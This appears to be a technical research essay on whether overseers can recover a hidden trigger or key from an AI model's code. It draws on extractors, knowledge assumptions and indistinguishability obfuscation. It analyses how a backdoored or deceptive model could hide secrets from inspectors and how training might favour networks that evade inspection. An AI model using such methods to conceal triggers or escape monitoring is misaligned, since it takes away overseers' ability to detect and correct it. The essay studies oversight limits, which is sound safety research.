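*Hashmarks* (2023) proposes the same arrangement for checking whether an AI system has dangerous expert knowledge. Experts write questions and answers, hash each answer together with its question using a deliberately slow hash function, and share only the questions and the hashes. The auditor can then recognise a correct answer without having it on file. If a model stored a hash as its trigger, an inspector would learn less from it than from RSA-2048, where the inspector at least knows that the number's factors would pass the test. A bare hash could stand for any phrase, though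 whoever planted it may well know which one.

However, the overseer may not need the triggering input. Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe a dangerous input instead of producing one, so "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" would be acceptable. Hubinger notes that the overseer must then judge how the model would behave on inputs that nobody can generate. He suggests this might be feasible if the overseer is a strengthened version of the model, because it should then know of any condition that the model knows of.

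A commenter on the forum post suggests the more direct method of letting the adversary make limited changes to the model's internals. If the model contains a circuit for "if RSA-2048 is factored, behave badly", a small change could turn it into "behave badly", and the developer could observe the resulting behavior. The commenter concedes that this might make harmless models look dangerous. A well-behaved model might contain a circuit that predicts what a hostile opponent will do, and the adversary could make the model act on those predictions.

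If the inspector can read the test, either method could give the overseer grounds to reject the model without anyone factoring anything. White-box access helps here even though there is no secret to recover. But another commenter points out that the model could obfuscate the test. Telling whether two circuits compute the same function takes a lot of computation in general, and the adversary might need to make very large changes before the model behaved as if it had seen the factors.

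## What it means for an agent to know a secret

Premise 2 is that an agent that used a secret had the secret, or an equivalent, in its state. This is trivial if the whole agent counts as an equivalent of its own key. Also, an agent that stores the number RSA-2048 stores something that determines the factors, but nobody would say it has them. Cryptographers deal with this by saying that a program knows a value if an efficient procedure, called an *extractor*, can recover the value from the program.

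### Rerunning the agent

This test comes from the study of *proofs of knowledge*, in which one program, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that it knows something. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea without formally defining it, and Bellare and Goldreich's *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (1992) set out to provide a sound definition.

One of their examples is a remote login. Alice multiplies two secret primes to get N, picks a secret number Y, and registers N with the computer together with X, the remainder when Y² is divided by N. If N is 3233 and Y is 100, for example, then X is 301. To log in, she proves that she knows a square root of X modulo N without revealing it. Finding such a root without the primes is as hard as factoring N.

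In a standard protocol for this, Alice picks a random number, say 70, and sends the remainder of its square, 1667. The computer then requests a square root of either 1667 or 1667 × 301. Alice would answer the first request with 70 and the second with 534, the remainder of 70 × 100. The computer can check either answer by squaring it. One answer alone reveals nothing, because Alice picks a new random number for every login. But anyone who has both answers can divide 534 by 70, working with remainders, and get 100.

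Someone with a copy of Alice's program can get both answers, though the remote computer never does. They save the program's state after it sends 1667, ask one question, then restore the saved state and ask the other. Cryptographers call this *rewinding*. It takes two runs and doesn't require understanding the program.

An impostor can prepare for one question but not for both, so it passes half the time. Bellare and Goldreich call the chance of passing without knowing the secret the *knowledge error*, and give it as 1/2 for a graph protocol with the same structure. If a prover succeeds with probability p and the knowledge error is κ, they require the extractor to find the secret in an expected number of steps proportional to 1/(p − κ). With κ = 1/2, extracting the secret from a prover that succeeds 51% of the time may therefore take fifty times as long as from one that always succeeds. Repeating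 the protocol for twenty rounds reduces the error to about one in a million.

One extractor has to work for every prover. It may run the prover, but it does not get the prover's private inputs or random choices. Bellare and Goldreich withhold these because they want to define only the knowledge that a prover demonstrates in the exchange. An inspector, however, is looking for knowledge that an agent has not demonstrated.

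Moreover, in the oversight game the agent outputs y and stops, so the overseer cannot ask it a second question about the same x. The overseer can rerun it on other inputs, but this may be useless. The slides by Bitansky and colleagues use the agent described earlier, which combines a stored key s with an incoming number k to make a random-looking x. Rerunning it with a different k returns the image of a different x, which looks unrelated to the first. The overseer could get equally helpful strings by applying the function to random inputs. An extractor that only reruns this agent would have to invert the one-way function, so the extractor needs the agent's code.

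### Extractable functions

Canetti and Dakdouk extended the test to programs that output a single string. A function is *extractable* if every efficient program that outputs an image "knows" a preimage, meaning that an extractor given the program's private inputs and random choices can compute one. If the function were fixed in advance, a program could always copy an image from its input without knowing a preimage. They therefore use a family of functions, and a random number k selects the function f_k after the program is fixed.

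Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2016), in *On the Existence of Extractable One-Way Functions*, write out the condition with a further input z. This is the *advice*, or auxiliary input: information that the program has before it starts, such as trained weights. They count the agent's random choices as part of it. The condition is:

*For every efficient agent A there is an efficient extractor E such that, for every advice z and a randomly chosen k, there is only a negligible chance that A(k, z) outputs an image of f_k while E(k, z) fails to output a preimage of it.*

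"Negligible" means that the chance shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the key length n grows.

Canetti and Dakdouk point out that this can hold even if nobody can recognise an image. That would help greatly in Arbital's second example, where B wants strings that are *not* of the form O(111x). Suppose B replaced O with a family of hash functions, chose one at random after training, and had an extractor for strings of the bad form. B would run the extractor and hash its output. If the result matched y, B would know that the string is bad. Otherwise the string would almost certainly be good, and an honest agent would no longer need to prove that no x exists.

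### Which extractor?

The condition starts with "for every agent there is an extractor". This is weaker than "there is an extractor that works for every agent", just as "every lock has a key" is weaker than "one key opens every lock".

The weaker statement can be true without helping an inspector. For an agent that only outputs one stored hash y, an extractor exists, namely the one-line program that prints y's preimage x. That program is fast and always right, but nobody can write it without already having x.

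The condition above rules out this trick by putting "for every advice z" last. The extractor is fixed before z is chosen, so it cannot have the answer to a particular z built in. Bitansky and colleagues call z *common* advice because the agent and the extractor both get it. With *individual* advice, the extractor instead gets its own z′, which may depend on the agent's advice in ways that can't be computed efficiently. For instance, if the agent's advice is obfuscated code, z′ may be the same code, unobfuscated. An inspector who is given the agent does not also get z′.

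| Order of the quantifiers | What the extractor may be tailored to | What it gives an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| One extractor for every agent | Nothing | One tool for all agents |
| For every agent an extractor, for every advice | The agent's program, but not its advice | One tool for all advice given to that program |
| For every agent with its advice, an extractor with its own | Everything, including facts nobody can compute | Only the assurance that a tool exists |

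For neural networks, the second row is nearly as good as the first. Let A be the ordinary software that runs a network, and let the advice z be the network's weights. The same software runs every network, so an extractor for A must work for all possible weights. An inspector would want such an extractor, but Bitansky and colleagues prove, under a plausible assumption about obfuscation, that no one-way function has one if the advice can be arbitrarily long.

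If an efficient method can read any agent's code and produce an extractor for that agent, then running the method followed by the extractor it produces is a universal extractor. An inspector who works out a separate extractor for each agent therefore still needs a universal one, unless they accept that their method will fail on some agents.

### Two numbers with the same exponent

The best-known case in which cryptographers simply assume premise 2 is the *knowledge-of-exponent assumption*, which Ivan Damgård proposed in 1992. We can illustrate it with small numbers, using arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

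The overseer picks a secret power, here 3, and gives the agent 2 and 2³ = 8. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The agent has to output two numbers, the second of which is the first raised to the secret power. It can do this by choosing an x and raising both given numbers to the power x. With x = 5, it gets 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9, and 8⁵ = 32,768, which leaves 16. This pair works because 9³ = 729 also leaves 16. The assumption is that there is essentially no other way to produce such a pair, so that for every efficient agent that outputs one, there is an extractor that takes the same inputs and outputs x.

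Anyone can see that the secret power is 3 when the numbers are this small. In real use the numbers are hundreds of digits long, and finding the power is called the *discrete logarithm* problem, which has no known efficient solution on ordinary computers.

The assumption is plausible because the agent must output a second number along with 2^x. If it only had to output 2^x, it could pick 9 at random from the eleven possible values without knowing the exponent 5. With two numbers, only 11 of the 121 possible pairs are valid, and at realistic sizes a random pair is almost never valid. The overseer must also keep the power secret, because an agent that learned it was 3 could pick 6, cube it to get 9, and have a valid pair without knowing an exponent.

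It is easy to overlook a method when claiming that only one exists, and Hada and Tanaka did so in their second assumption, which covers an agent that starts with two pairs. In the toy version, the agent gets 2 and 8 as before, and also 13 and 12, where 12 is the remainder of 13³. They assumed that an agent which outputs a valid pair must know an exponent that produces it from one of the two given pairs. Bellare and Palacio, in *The Knowledge-of-Exponent Assumptions and 3-Round Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, noticed that the agent can also multiply the pairs together. The product of 2 and 13 leaves 3, the product of 8 and 12 leaves 4, and (3, 4) is a valid pair because 3³ = 27 leaves 4. The agent produces this pair with two multiplications, without knowing which power of 2, or of 13, leaves 3.

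Bellare and Palacio then had to prove that no extractor could find such a power. Suppose one found that 2⁸ leaves 3. Since 3 came from 2 × 13, 2⁷ must leave 13, so 7 is the discrete logarithm of 13, a number the agent was given at random. If the extractor instead found a power of 13 that leaves 3, a little more algebra would give the same logarithm. So if discrete logarithms are hard to find, this agent has no extractor and the second assumption is false.

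The agent does know that it used each pair once. Bellare and Palacio repaired the assumption by letting the extractor return two exponents, one for each pair. Hada and Tanaka had an incomplete list of what could be used in place of the secret, like an inspector who searches for the private exponent 413 and overlooks the smaller exponents 53 and 49. Bellare and Palacio report no weakness in Damgård's original version of the assumption.

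### Assumptions that nobody can test

If factoring is easy, someone can prove it in public by factoring the product of two large random primes chosen by a referee. The assumption that factoring is hard is therefore *efficiently falsifiable*, which means that if it is false, someone can show this by solving a challenge that a referee can check with little computation. The cryptographer Moni Naor drew attention to assumptions of this kind in 2003.

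The knowledge-of-exponent assumption doesn't fit this pattern. To refute it, a sceptic has to present an agent that outputs valid pairs and has no extractor. The referee can check the pairs but cannot check that every possible extractor fails, because there are infinitely many. Cryptographers therefore call such assumptions *non-falsifiable*. The word is a little too strong, since Bellare and Palacio refuted one, but their proof had to cover all extractors at once, and it depends on discrete logarithms being hard.

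They also mention critics who object that these assumptions imply that someone can "reverse engineer" any adversary, and they accept the criticism. It also applies to the inspection argument, because if an inspector fails to find x in an agent after a year of trying, a defender of the argument can always say that a better tool would have found it. Believing the assumption doesn't provide that tool. Bitansky and colleagues write that before their work, every candidate for an extractable one-way function relied on an extractor that was only assumed to exist. They constructed explicit extractors, but only by limiting the agent's advice.

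### Ascribing beliefs to a computation

Paul Christiano had a different reason to specify what a computation knows. His universal overseer has to be better informed than any simpler computation C, so he needed a way to say what C believes. In *Towards formalizing universality* he lists several. For example, we can ask C directly if it answers questions, or, if it plays chess, assume that it is trying to win and infer what it must believe about the position.

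We can also define what C knows by how its output depends on the facts. Suppose C outputs 1 when given 113327, and would have output 0 if that number were composite. Then C "knows" that 113327 is prime. Christiano isn't sure this can be made precise, because 113327 is prime, and it is hard to say what a program would have done if arithmetic had been different.

Christiano does not choose between these procedures. The overseer has to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable procedure would ascribe, and the procedures don't have to be efficient, since nobody will carry them out. The main restriction is that the ascription must not do the "hard work". Someone could claim that a thermostat knows the factors of RSA-2048 by first factoring the number and then declaring that a reading of 20 degrees stands for the answer. The restriction rules this out because the factoring was done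 in making the ascription. Christiano concedes that "reasonable" is the least formal part of his definition and that he is going by examples.

One commenter objects that nobody can deduce an agent's beliefs from its outputs without assuming something about how it reasons. Christiano says in the comments that he doesn't need there to be a fact about what C really believes. He argues that if a procedure ascribes silly beliefs to C, the overseer can easily do better, and that C is only hard to match where it has done real work that makes its beliefs accurate.

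The overseer may use C as a hint, for example by sharing weights and activations with a neural network throughout training, and ideally it needs only slightly more computing power than C. In Christiano's example, C proposes a design for a computer with a hidden backdoor. If the backdoor would work, a universal overseer knows about it. Universality requires one overseer scheme that works for every C, so its quantifier order is closer to that of a single extractor for all agents than to that of a separate extractor for each. But the overseer only has to know about the backdoor, which may be possible without knowing the key that opens it.

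### A key that the program has not worked out

Under both extractors and ascribed beliefs, a program gets no credit for work it hasn't done. Extractors enforce this with a limit on running time. Christiano's rule against hard work is vaguer, but it also excludes the one-line program that prints x, which meets the time limit only because somebody did all the hard work when writing it. Common advice excludes that program too, while individual advice allows it, so common advice is much closer to what Christiano has in mind.

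Suppose a program looks for the factors of 3233 by trying each prime in turn, and someone stops it after 47. Its memory contains 3233 and 47. Together with the code, these determine what the program would eventually print: 53 and 61. Here the next step would find the factors, but for a 617-digit number the rest of the search would be infeasible.

In the large version, an extractor that works for every such number would have to factor the number unaided, so the program doesn't know the factors. Christiano's approach gives the same answer, because anyone who ascribes the factors to the program by running it to the end has done the hard work themselves. Asking how the program's behaviour depends on the facts gives a more exact result for the small version. The program would have stopped earlier if any prime up to 47 divided 3233, so it knows that none does, and that is all it has learned about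 the factors. This is the right answer for oversight, because an agent in this state can't base its choice of outputs on 53, so the factors give it no advantage over B.

Two of the definitions give a less useful answer. Under the one that allows individual advice, the program that prints 53 and 61 counts as an extractor. Under the other, Bellare and Goldreich count each consultation of the prover as one step, however long the prover takes to reply, so a prover that completes an infeasible search and then passes the login test counts as knowing the secret. They intend this, and remark that a machine with no time limit may know facts that nobody could deduce even in double exponential time. This is sensible for a machine that has finished its computation, but an overseer would still have to do the computation.

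The harder case is a program that computes x in a second with obfuscated code. If no efficient extractor can get x out, the program doesn't know x by the cryptographic definition. Yet Bitansky and colleagues say of such a program that x "is actually known, but only by an underlying obfuscated computation". Christiano's standard seems closer to this looser sense, because the program has computed x and an ascription procedure need not be efficient.

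An overseer should care about the looser sense, since an agent can benefit from using x whether or not anyone else can read it. The cryptographic sense also makes premise 2 of the inspection argument assume much of premise 4. If "the agent knows x" means that an efficient extractor can recover x, someone who doubts that the secret is recoverable has no reason to accept premise 2. The looser sense requires only that the agent's computation used x, so premise 4 still needs its own argument.

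## Programs whose secrets cannot be recovered from their code

Premise 4 is the claim that the inspector can feasibly recover the secret. Christiano's counterexample was an obfuscated program that uses a secret without revealing it. Whether such programs exist depends on how much obfuscation can hide.

Programmers can write working code that is very hard to read. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2012) reprints an example, a Morse code translator that won a 1998 contest for obfuscated C code. In 1976, Diffie and Hellman suggested making a public-key cipher by compiling an ordinary encryption program into machine code too confusing for anyone to reverse. But a patient reader can often untangle confusing code, and nobody can prove how long it will take. To prove anything about obfuscation, cryptographers first had to define what obfuscated code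 must hide.

### Code as a sealed box

Ideally, the code would be no more useful than a sealed box that runs it. An obfuscator O would turn any program P into a program O(P) that behaves the same way and is at most polynomially larger and slower. Barak and colleagues call the remaining condition the *virtual black-box* property. Anything an efficient reader can compute from O(P) must also be computable by someone who can only run P on inputs of their choice. In the formal version, the reader A outputs a single bit, and for every such A there must be an efficient simulator S, with only black-box access to P, such that the difference

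|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]|

is negligible. The limit of one bit makes the condition as easy as possible to meet. Without it, the condition fails at once, because a reader of O(P) can copy out a program that computes P, and someone who can only query P usually can't write one.

Barak and colleagues prove that even the one-bit version is impossible in general. Let α and β be random 128-bit strings. A program C returns β if its input is α, and a string of zeros otherwise. Another program, D, takes a program as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

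Anyone who has the code of both programs can run D on C and get a 1. This works even if both are obfuscated, because the obfuscated programs still behave like C and D. But someone who can only submit queries would have to guess α to get anything except zeros from C, and D returns 0 for practically every program they could write. They therefore can't distinguish C from a program that always returns zeros, on which D would return 0. So the code reveals a bit that black-box access does not. C and D can be combined into a single program with this property by adding an input bit that chooses between them.

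This argument works for programs that accept inputs of any length, but a circuit has a fixed input size, so D might be too small to take in the obfuscated code of C. Barak and colleagues therefore change D so that it gives out the bits of α in encrypted form, combines any two encrypted bits by any logical operation on request, and reveals α to anyone who submits an encryption of β. Only someone who has the circuit for C can work through it gate by gate on the encrypted α, get an encrypted β, and submit that to D to learn α.

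If one-way functions exist, a further addition to the construction produces programs whose complete source code anyone can rebuild from any program that behaves the same way. Rebuilding it takes time roughly quadratic in the running time of the program they start from. With only black-box access, no efficient algorithm can even distinguish one particular bit of the source from a coin toss.

For such programs, premise 4 holds no matter how the agent's code is written. Barak and colleagues also construct signature schemes that are secure by the usual definition, but anyone can compute the private key from the code of any program that signs with it. If a neural network had learned to sign with one of these schemes, an inspector could treat its weights as a program and compute the key without interpreting any activations.

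The network would have to sign correctly, though. Barak and colleagues extend their main result to obfuscators that introduce occasional errors, but only if, for every input, the obfuscator's random choices are unlikely to cause an error. A trained network that always fails on the same few inputs does not meet this condition.

An agent with something to hide would also avoid these schemes. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether some useful class of programs can be obfuscated. Restricting the class to simple programs would not be enough. If factoring is hard, the counterexample fits into circuits closely related to neural networks, with a constant number of layers and gates that compare a sum of their inputs with a threshold.

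So there are programs whose code always reveals more than their behaviour does, but the program an inspector has may not be one of them. To defeat the inspector, an obfuscator only needs to hide x in that program, not everything about every program.

### Programs that nobody can tell apart

Barak and colleagues also proposed weaker definitions that their proof does not rule out, including *indistinguishability obfuscation*, or iO. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) defines it for two circuits C₀ and C₁ of the same size that give the same output on every input. An efficient obfuscator satisfies the definition if no efficient test can distinguish the obfuscated C₀ from the obfuscated C₁.

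This guarantee may not hide anything useful. In the toy RSA key, for example, the signing exponents 413 and 1193 produce exactly the same signatures. If two equally large programs each use one of these exponents, iO guarantees that an inspector given an obfuscated version of one program cannot tell which exponent it was built with. But the inspector might still be able to extract some exponent that works, and any working exponent is enough to forge signatures.

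iO does hide a secret if an equally large program can do the same job without containing it. If an inspector could read the secret from the obfuscated version of the program that has it, this would distinguish it from the obfuscated version of the program that doesn't. For the contrived programs of Barak and colleagues, no such substitute exists, since every equivalent program gives away the source, and so iO cannot hide it either.

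ARC writes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists, and describes it as hiding everything about an algorithm except its input-output behaviour. That description is accurate if "behaviour" means the complete table of inputs and outputs, which for most programs is far too long to write out. Hiding everything except what an observer can learn by running the program is a stronger property, called virtual black-box obfuscation, which iO does not guarantee.

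### An agent that defeats every extractor

In 2016, Bitansky, Canetti, Paneth and Rosen proved that if iO exists, no family of one-way functions is extractable when the agent's advice can have any polynomial length. Bitansky, Eizenstadt and Paneth point out in *Weakly Extractable One-Way Functions* that this holds even if the extractor has the agent's code. An extractor with the code and the input can run the agent and record its every state, so a log of activations would give it no new information.

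As before, a random number k selects the function f_k after the agent is fixed, and the agent has to output an image under f_k. The agent in the proof is a plain interpreter that runs whatever program its advice contains, much as ordinary neural-network software runs whatever weights it is given.

The advice is an obfuscated version of a program P. Like the earlier agent, P stores a random key s, makes a new x for each k, and outputs f_k(x). It computes x as F_s(k), where F is a *pseudorandom function*, meaning that nobody without s can efficiently tell its outputs from random strings.

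To apply iO, the proof needs an equivalent program that doesn't contain x. No program can handle every k without x, but the proof only has to remove x for one value, k*. This requires a *punctured* key, which computes F everywhere except at k*.

A standard way to make such a key uses a tree of numbers. The key s is at the root, and a public procedure turns the number at any point into two random-looking numbers, one for branch 0 and one for branch 1. The bits of k give the path to follow, and F_s(k) is the number at the end. Suppose k has three bits and k* is 101. The punctured key consists of the numbers at the points 0, 11 and 100. The number at 0 can be used to compute F_s for the four inputs that begin with 0, and the number at 11 for the two that begin with 11. The number at 100 is F_s(100). Together these cover every input except 101. For a 128-bit k, the punctured key consists of only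 128 numbers, whereas a table of all the other outputs would have about 3.4 × 10^38 entries.

The proof assumes that some extractor E, given k* and the obfuscated P, finds a preimage of P's output with probability p. The proof then changes the program in stages.

1. Replace P with a program P′ that has the image written in. On input k*, P′ prints the stored value y* = f_k*(F_s(k*)). On every other input it does what P does, using the punctured key. P and P′ behave identically, and one can pad them to the same size, so by iO no efficient test distinguishes their obfuscated versions. Running E and applying f_k* to its answer is an efficient test. E must therefore succeed about as often as before.
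2. Replace F_s(k*) with a truly random x*, so that y* = f_k*(x*). The punctured key gives no help in telling the two apart, so E's success rate again barely changes.
3. Use E to invert the function. Someone who receives k* and y*, but not x*, can choose their own s, puncture it at k*, write y* into P′ and obfuscate the result. They give this to E, which returns a preimage of y* with probability close to p.

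Since f is one-way, p must be negligible. The extractor fails on practically every run.

To illustrate the first step with small numbers, let f_k(x) be the remainder when k^x is divided by 23, and suppose F_s(5) = 8. On input 5, P computes the 8 and then prints f_5(8), which is 16. P′ contains an instruction to print 16 on input 5, so it does not need the 8. An inspector who could read the 8 out of the obfuscated P would know that the program was P and not P′.

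Only premise 4 fails. P uses x, so premises 1 and 2 hold in the looser sense of knowing, and premise 3 holds because the inspector can log everything.

The overseer might not need x if it could tell another way that y is bad. In Arbital's second example, B wants strings that are *not* of the form O(111x). Suppose f_k produces the bad strings, and its outputs on random inputs look random. One can then extend the argument by replacing y* with a random string, which is almost certainly good. No efficient inspector would notice the swap, so inspecting the code does not help B score that output. Making a cheating agent look honest for every k would take a separate swap for each k. That is exponentially many swaps, so it needs a stronger, "subexponential" form of security, which the construction by Jain and colleagues has under their assumptions.

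The proof also depends on E having no control over k. *Weakly Extractable One-Way Functions* relaxes this by letting the extractor read the agent's code and then pick k, together with a preimage of whatever the agent will output for that k. The chosen k must look random, and the function must be hard to invert for every valid k, so the extractor can't pick a k that makes inversion easy. An overseer who sets the agent's task could use such an extractor. But Bitansky, Eizenstadt and Paneth leave open whether one can be constructed explicitly, under standard assumptions, for agents with unlimited advice. The extractor would also be useless against an agent that chose its own hash function.

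### What iO rests on

Nobody has proved that iO exists. Before 2020, every construction relied on an assumption its designers had invented for it, and other cryptographers broke several of these assumptions. Jain and colleagues replaced them with four assumptions that researchers had already studied for other reasons.

Two of the four assumptions concern linear equations with errors. In *learning with errors*, or LWE, the task is to distinguish a long list of slightly wrong equations in some hidden numbers from random data. In *learning parity with noise*, most of the equations are exact and a few are completely wrong. Jain and colleagues trace the second problem to work on error-correcting codes in the 1950s, and report almost no progress since then on solving it efficiently. The third assumption concerns a relative of the discrete logarithm problem in groups connected by a *bilinear map*,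 which combines an element from each of two groups. The last is that some generator can stretch a short random string into a longer random-looking one even though each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits.

Later work reduced the four assumptions to three, according to *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* (Hsieh, Jain and Lin, 2025). The constructions still use bilinear maps, which leaves them open to attack by a quantum computer. An overseer with a large quantum computer might therefore be able to undo the obfuscation, even though it still couldn't invert SHA-256.

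Cryptographers have tried to close this gap with variants of LWE, which has no known efficient quantum attack. In these proposals, the program stays encrypted while it runs, and the user gets "hints" that decrypt only the final output. It is hard to release such hints without revealing more. Hsieh and colleagues report attacks or counterexamples against all the earlier assumptions of this kind that they examined. They propose a new assumption in which the hints look random on their own, and they find no way to apply the known attacks to it. *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025), presented at the same conference, makes another lattice-based proposal. Both proposals are recent, and given the problems found in earlier ones, it seems too early to rely on either.

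A claimed attack on iO can be hard to verify, because a referee would have to check that two circuits agree on every input, which can take exponential time. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) shows that an efficiently falsifiable variant can replace iO for some purposes. But in the proof against extractors, the check is easy because P′ agrees with P by construction.

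But obfuscated programs take too long to run. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, last revised in June 2026, write that iO "remains far from practical". They estimate that they have sped up one stage, the conversion of a special kind of encryption into iO, by a factor of at least 2^118, and that this stage now takes less than 10^−31 percent of the total time needed to run the obfuscated program. If it took one nanosecond, the whole run would take more than 10^24 seconds, or about two million times the age of the universe. PSE's *Machina iO*, the roadmap of a project on practical iO, lists "≥64-bit obfuscation" as a focus for 2026 and gives its own completion as 10%.

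### How far the theorem reaches

This slowness does not affect the theorem, which only requires the obfuscated program to run in polynomial time. But it gives an overseer less reason to worry, because with current methods an agent containing such a program could not compute even one hash in a practical amount of time.

The theorem is also about which agents can exist, but an inspector only has to deal with those that somebody builds or trains. The designer of the agent in the proof chose P and ran an obfuscator on it. Gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting its weights in many small steps towards a better score, has no obfuscation step, and the theorem gives no reason to think it would produce an equivalent result.

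There are two reasons to doubt that training would produce an obfuscated program. Such a program works only if all its parts fit together, so training would have to find it with little reward for partial progress. Ordinary scores also give no credit for being hard to read. This second reason is weaker if the inspector's findings affect the score, because training then favours networks whose secrets the inspector misses. Those networks would only have to defeat the inspector they faced, which might be much easier than achieving anything as strong as iO.

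The theorem also doesn't imply that every signing program can hide its key. Anyone who could follow the arithmetic could recover the toy signer's exponent, and anyone with a signing program for the special schemes of Barak and colleagues can recover its key, however the program is written. Whether an RSA signing program can hide its exponent seems to be an open question. The theorem's proof depends on puncturing the key of F at one input, and an RSA exponent has no obvious punctured version that signs every message except one.

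An overseer could also refuse to trust any agent with a part the overseer cannot understand. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it doesn't require recovering x, but it may exclude nearly every agent, because a trained network usually starts out less intelligible than most programs.

If iO exists, the theorem rules out a recovery method that works on every agent, whatever its origin. This limit matters most when the overseer did not train the agent, or when someone had a motive to tamper with it. Cryptographers have shown, under standard assumptions, that a malicious trainer can give certain kinds of model backdoors that no efficient inspection will detect. ARC accepts that analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had obfuscated them in this way, and proposes watching the training process instead.

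## Conditions under which recovery becomes possible

The theorem against extractors applies when the agent's advice can have any length, the extractor has no control over the function's key, and the inspector sees only the finished program. The proof fails if any one of these conditions changes, but that alone doesn't produce a working extractor. An overseer can also just watch for inputs that trigger hidden behaviour, without recovering the secret.

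### Agents shorter than their own output

In the paper that contains the theorem, Bitansky and colleagues also constructed one-way functions with an explicit extractor that works on every agent whose advice is shorter than a limit they set in advance. The agent can still run for any polynomial amount of time.

Bitansky and colleagues start with a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. Suppose it turns 128 bits into 256. An agent outputs a 256-bit string y, and the inspector wants a solution for it. They accept as a solution any program of at most 128 bits that prints y, rather than requiring the 128 bits that went into the generator.

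Someone who has only y can't feasibly find such a program. There are fewer than 2^129 programs of this length but 2^256 possible strings, so a truly random string has less than a 1 in 2^127 chance of having one. If someone could find short programs for the generator's outputs, they could tell those outputs from random strings, which would mean that the generator had failed. But suppose the agent, including its advice, is itself at most 128 bits long. It prints y, so it is a solution, and the extractor only has to hand over a copy of the agent. (Real agents don't fit into 128 bits, but the designer of the function can make the output longer.)

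Obfuscation isn't an obstacle here because nobody has to read the agent's code. An unintelligible program below the limit is as good a solution as a readable one.

Checking a solution is harder, because even a very short program can take a very long time to run, so it may be impractical to run it and see whether it prints y. Bitansky and colleagues therefore add a *delegation scheme*, which lets someone who has run a program prove its result to others with a short proof. The time needed to check the proof depends only on the logarithm of the program's running time. If the program takes a billion steps instead of a thousand, the logarithm only triples. A solution now consists of a program and a proof, and the extractor makes the proof by running the agent.

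The last step turns this solution into an ordinary preimage. Bitansky and colleagues give the function two branches, selected by the first 128 bits of the input. Unless these bits are all zeros, the function applies the generator to the rest of the input as usual. If they are, it reads the rest as a string y, a program and a proof that the program prints y, and outputs y if the proof is valid. A random input practically never begins with 128 zeros, so this branch hardly affects normal use. But the extractor can always use it to give a preimage of y, by returning 128 zeros followed by y, the agent's program and the proof.

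The extractor returns a preimage of y, but not the one the agent used. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether the agent's input began with 111. The extractor returns an input that begins with 128 zeros, which shows only that the agent's program printed y, and the overseer already knew that.

This is enough for the purpose Bitansky and colleagues had in mind, *zero-knowledge proofs*, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To show that such a proof reveals nothing else, they can use any solution that an ordinary participant could not have found. An overseer usually needs the agent's own solution, so it would need a function that ties the agent to a single input, for instance because no two inputs have the same output. Bitansky and colleagues leave open whether any extractable one-way function has this property, even for agents with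 no advice.

The construction also needs proofs that anyone can check. In 2016 the candidates relied on non-standard assumptions, but Bitansky, Eizenstadt and Paneth later noted that constructions from standard assumptions had since appeared.

None of this provides an extractor for SHA-256, which has no branch that accepts programs and whose 256-bit output is shorter than practically any agent. A network with 10 billion 16-bit weights contains 160 billion bits, or 20 gigabytes, and the limit would cover it only if every output of the function were longer than that. An overseer could set a task with such a function, but no agent would choose one to sign a message.

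However, a network may have a much shorter description than its weights. ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games without any training data. A random seed and a short program containing the games' rules and the training algorithm determine all of its weights. In principle, an extractor could use this program as the agent, with a proof that covers the whole training run as well as the final output. Producing that proof would take an enormous amount of computation. A short description of a language model would also be much harder to find, because it would have to include the training text.

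Recovering secrets from trained weights might also be easier than the theorem suggests. Bitansky and colleagues say the advice in their proof comes from a "rather contrived distribution". They know of no impossibility result for more ordinary advice, such as uniformly random strings, and leave open whether an extractable function exists for it. Weights from normal training are not uniformly random, but they are not deliberately obfuscated either. An extractor that worked on nearly all of them would not contradict the theorem.

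### Letting the inspector choose the key

In the proof against extractors, the program P′ stores the answer for only one key, k*. An extractor that chooses its own key can avoid k*, and the proof fails. In the toy version, P′ prints a stored 16 on input 5 but still computes an exponent on input 7.

With the weakly extractable functions of Bitansky, Eizenstadt and Paneth, the overseer first gets a key k and a preimage from the extractor, then gives the agent a task that uses k. This works only if the overseer knows exactly what the agent will do, including its random choices. An agent that draws new random numbers after receiving k could output the image of an input other than the extracted preimage.

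RSA would not qualify, because such a function has to be hard to invert for every valid key, even for whoever picked the key. Someone who picks the primes 61 and 53 can decrypt everything others encrypt with their product, 3233. Using RSA would break the zero-knowledge protocol of Bitansky, Eizenstadt and Paneth, because the party who picks the key is the one who might want to prove something false.

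An overseer that can choose the function has no reason to accept this restriction. It can choose a function with a trapdoor, keep the trapdoor, and read x from y without looking inside the agent. In Arbital's first example, it could ask for encryptions of 111x under its own public key instead of hashes of 111x, then decrypt each string and check the first three digits. For tasks that the overseer designs, this is much simpler than any extractor. It does not work against an agent that wants to hide a message in a cat picture, because that agent will not use the overseer's key.

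Weakly extractable functions therefore seem to have limited practical value for oversight. In 2020, Bitansky, Eizenstadt and Paneth had no construction of the plain version from standard assumptions. They offered no evidence that the function behind the knowledge-of-exponent assumption qualifies, though it might, even if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists.

They made more progress on a generalised version, in which a solution need not be a preimage. Assuming two other cryptographic tools exist, they proved that such functions exist if and only if there are three-message zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check. The function's key is a false statement together with the first message of such a proof. The agent plays the verifier, and its reply is the output. A solution is any third message that would convince the verifier of the false statement.

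Without the agent's code, finding a solution is infeasible, because a proof system must prevent people from proving false statements. With the code, the extractor can use a *simulator*, which every zero-knowledge proof must have. The simulator produces a convincing conversation by choosing its messages, including the first, to suit the verifier's program, and so it also chooses part of the key. A real prover can't do this because it must send its first message before receiving the reply.

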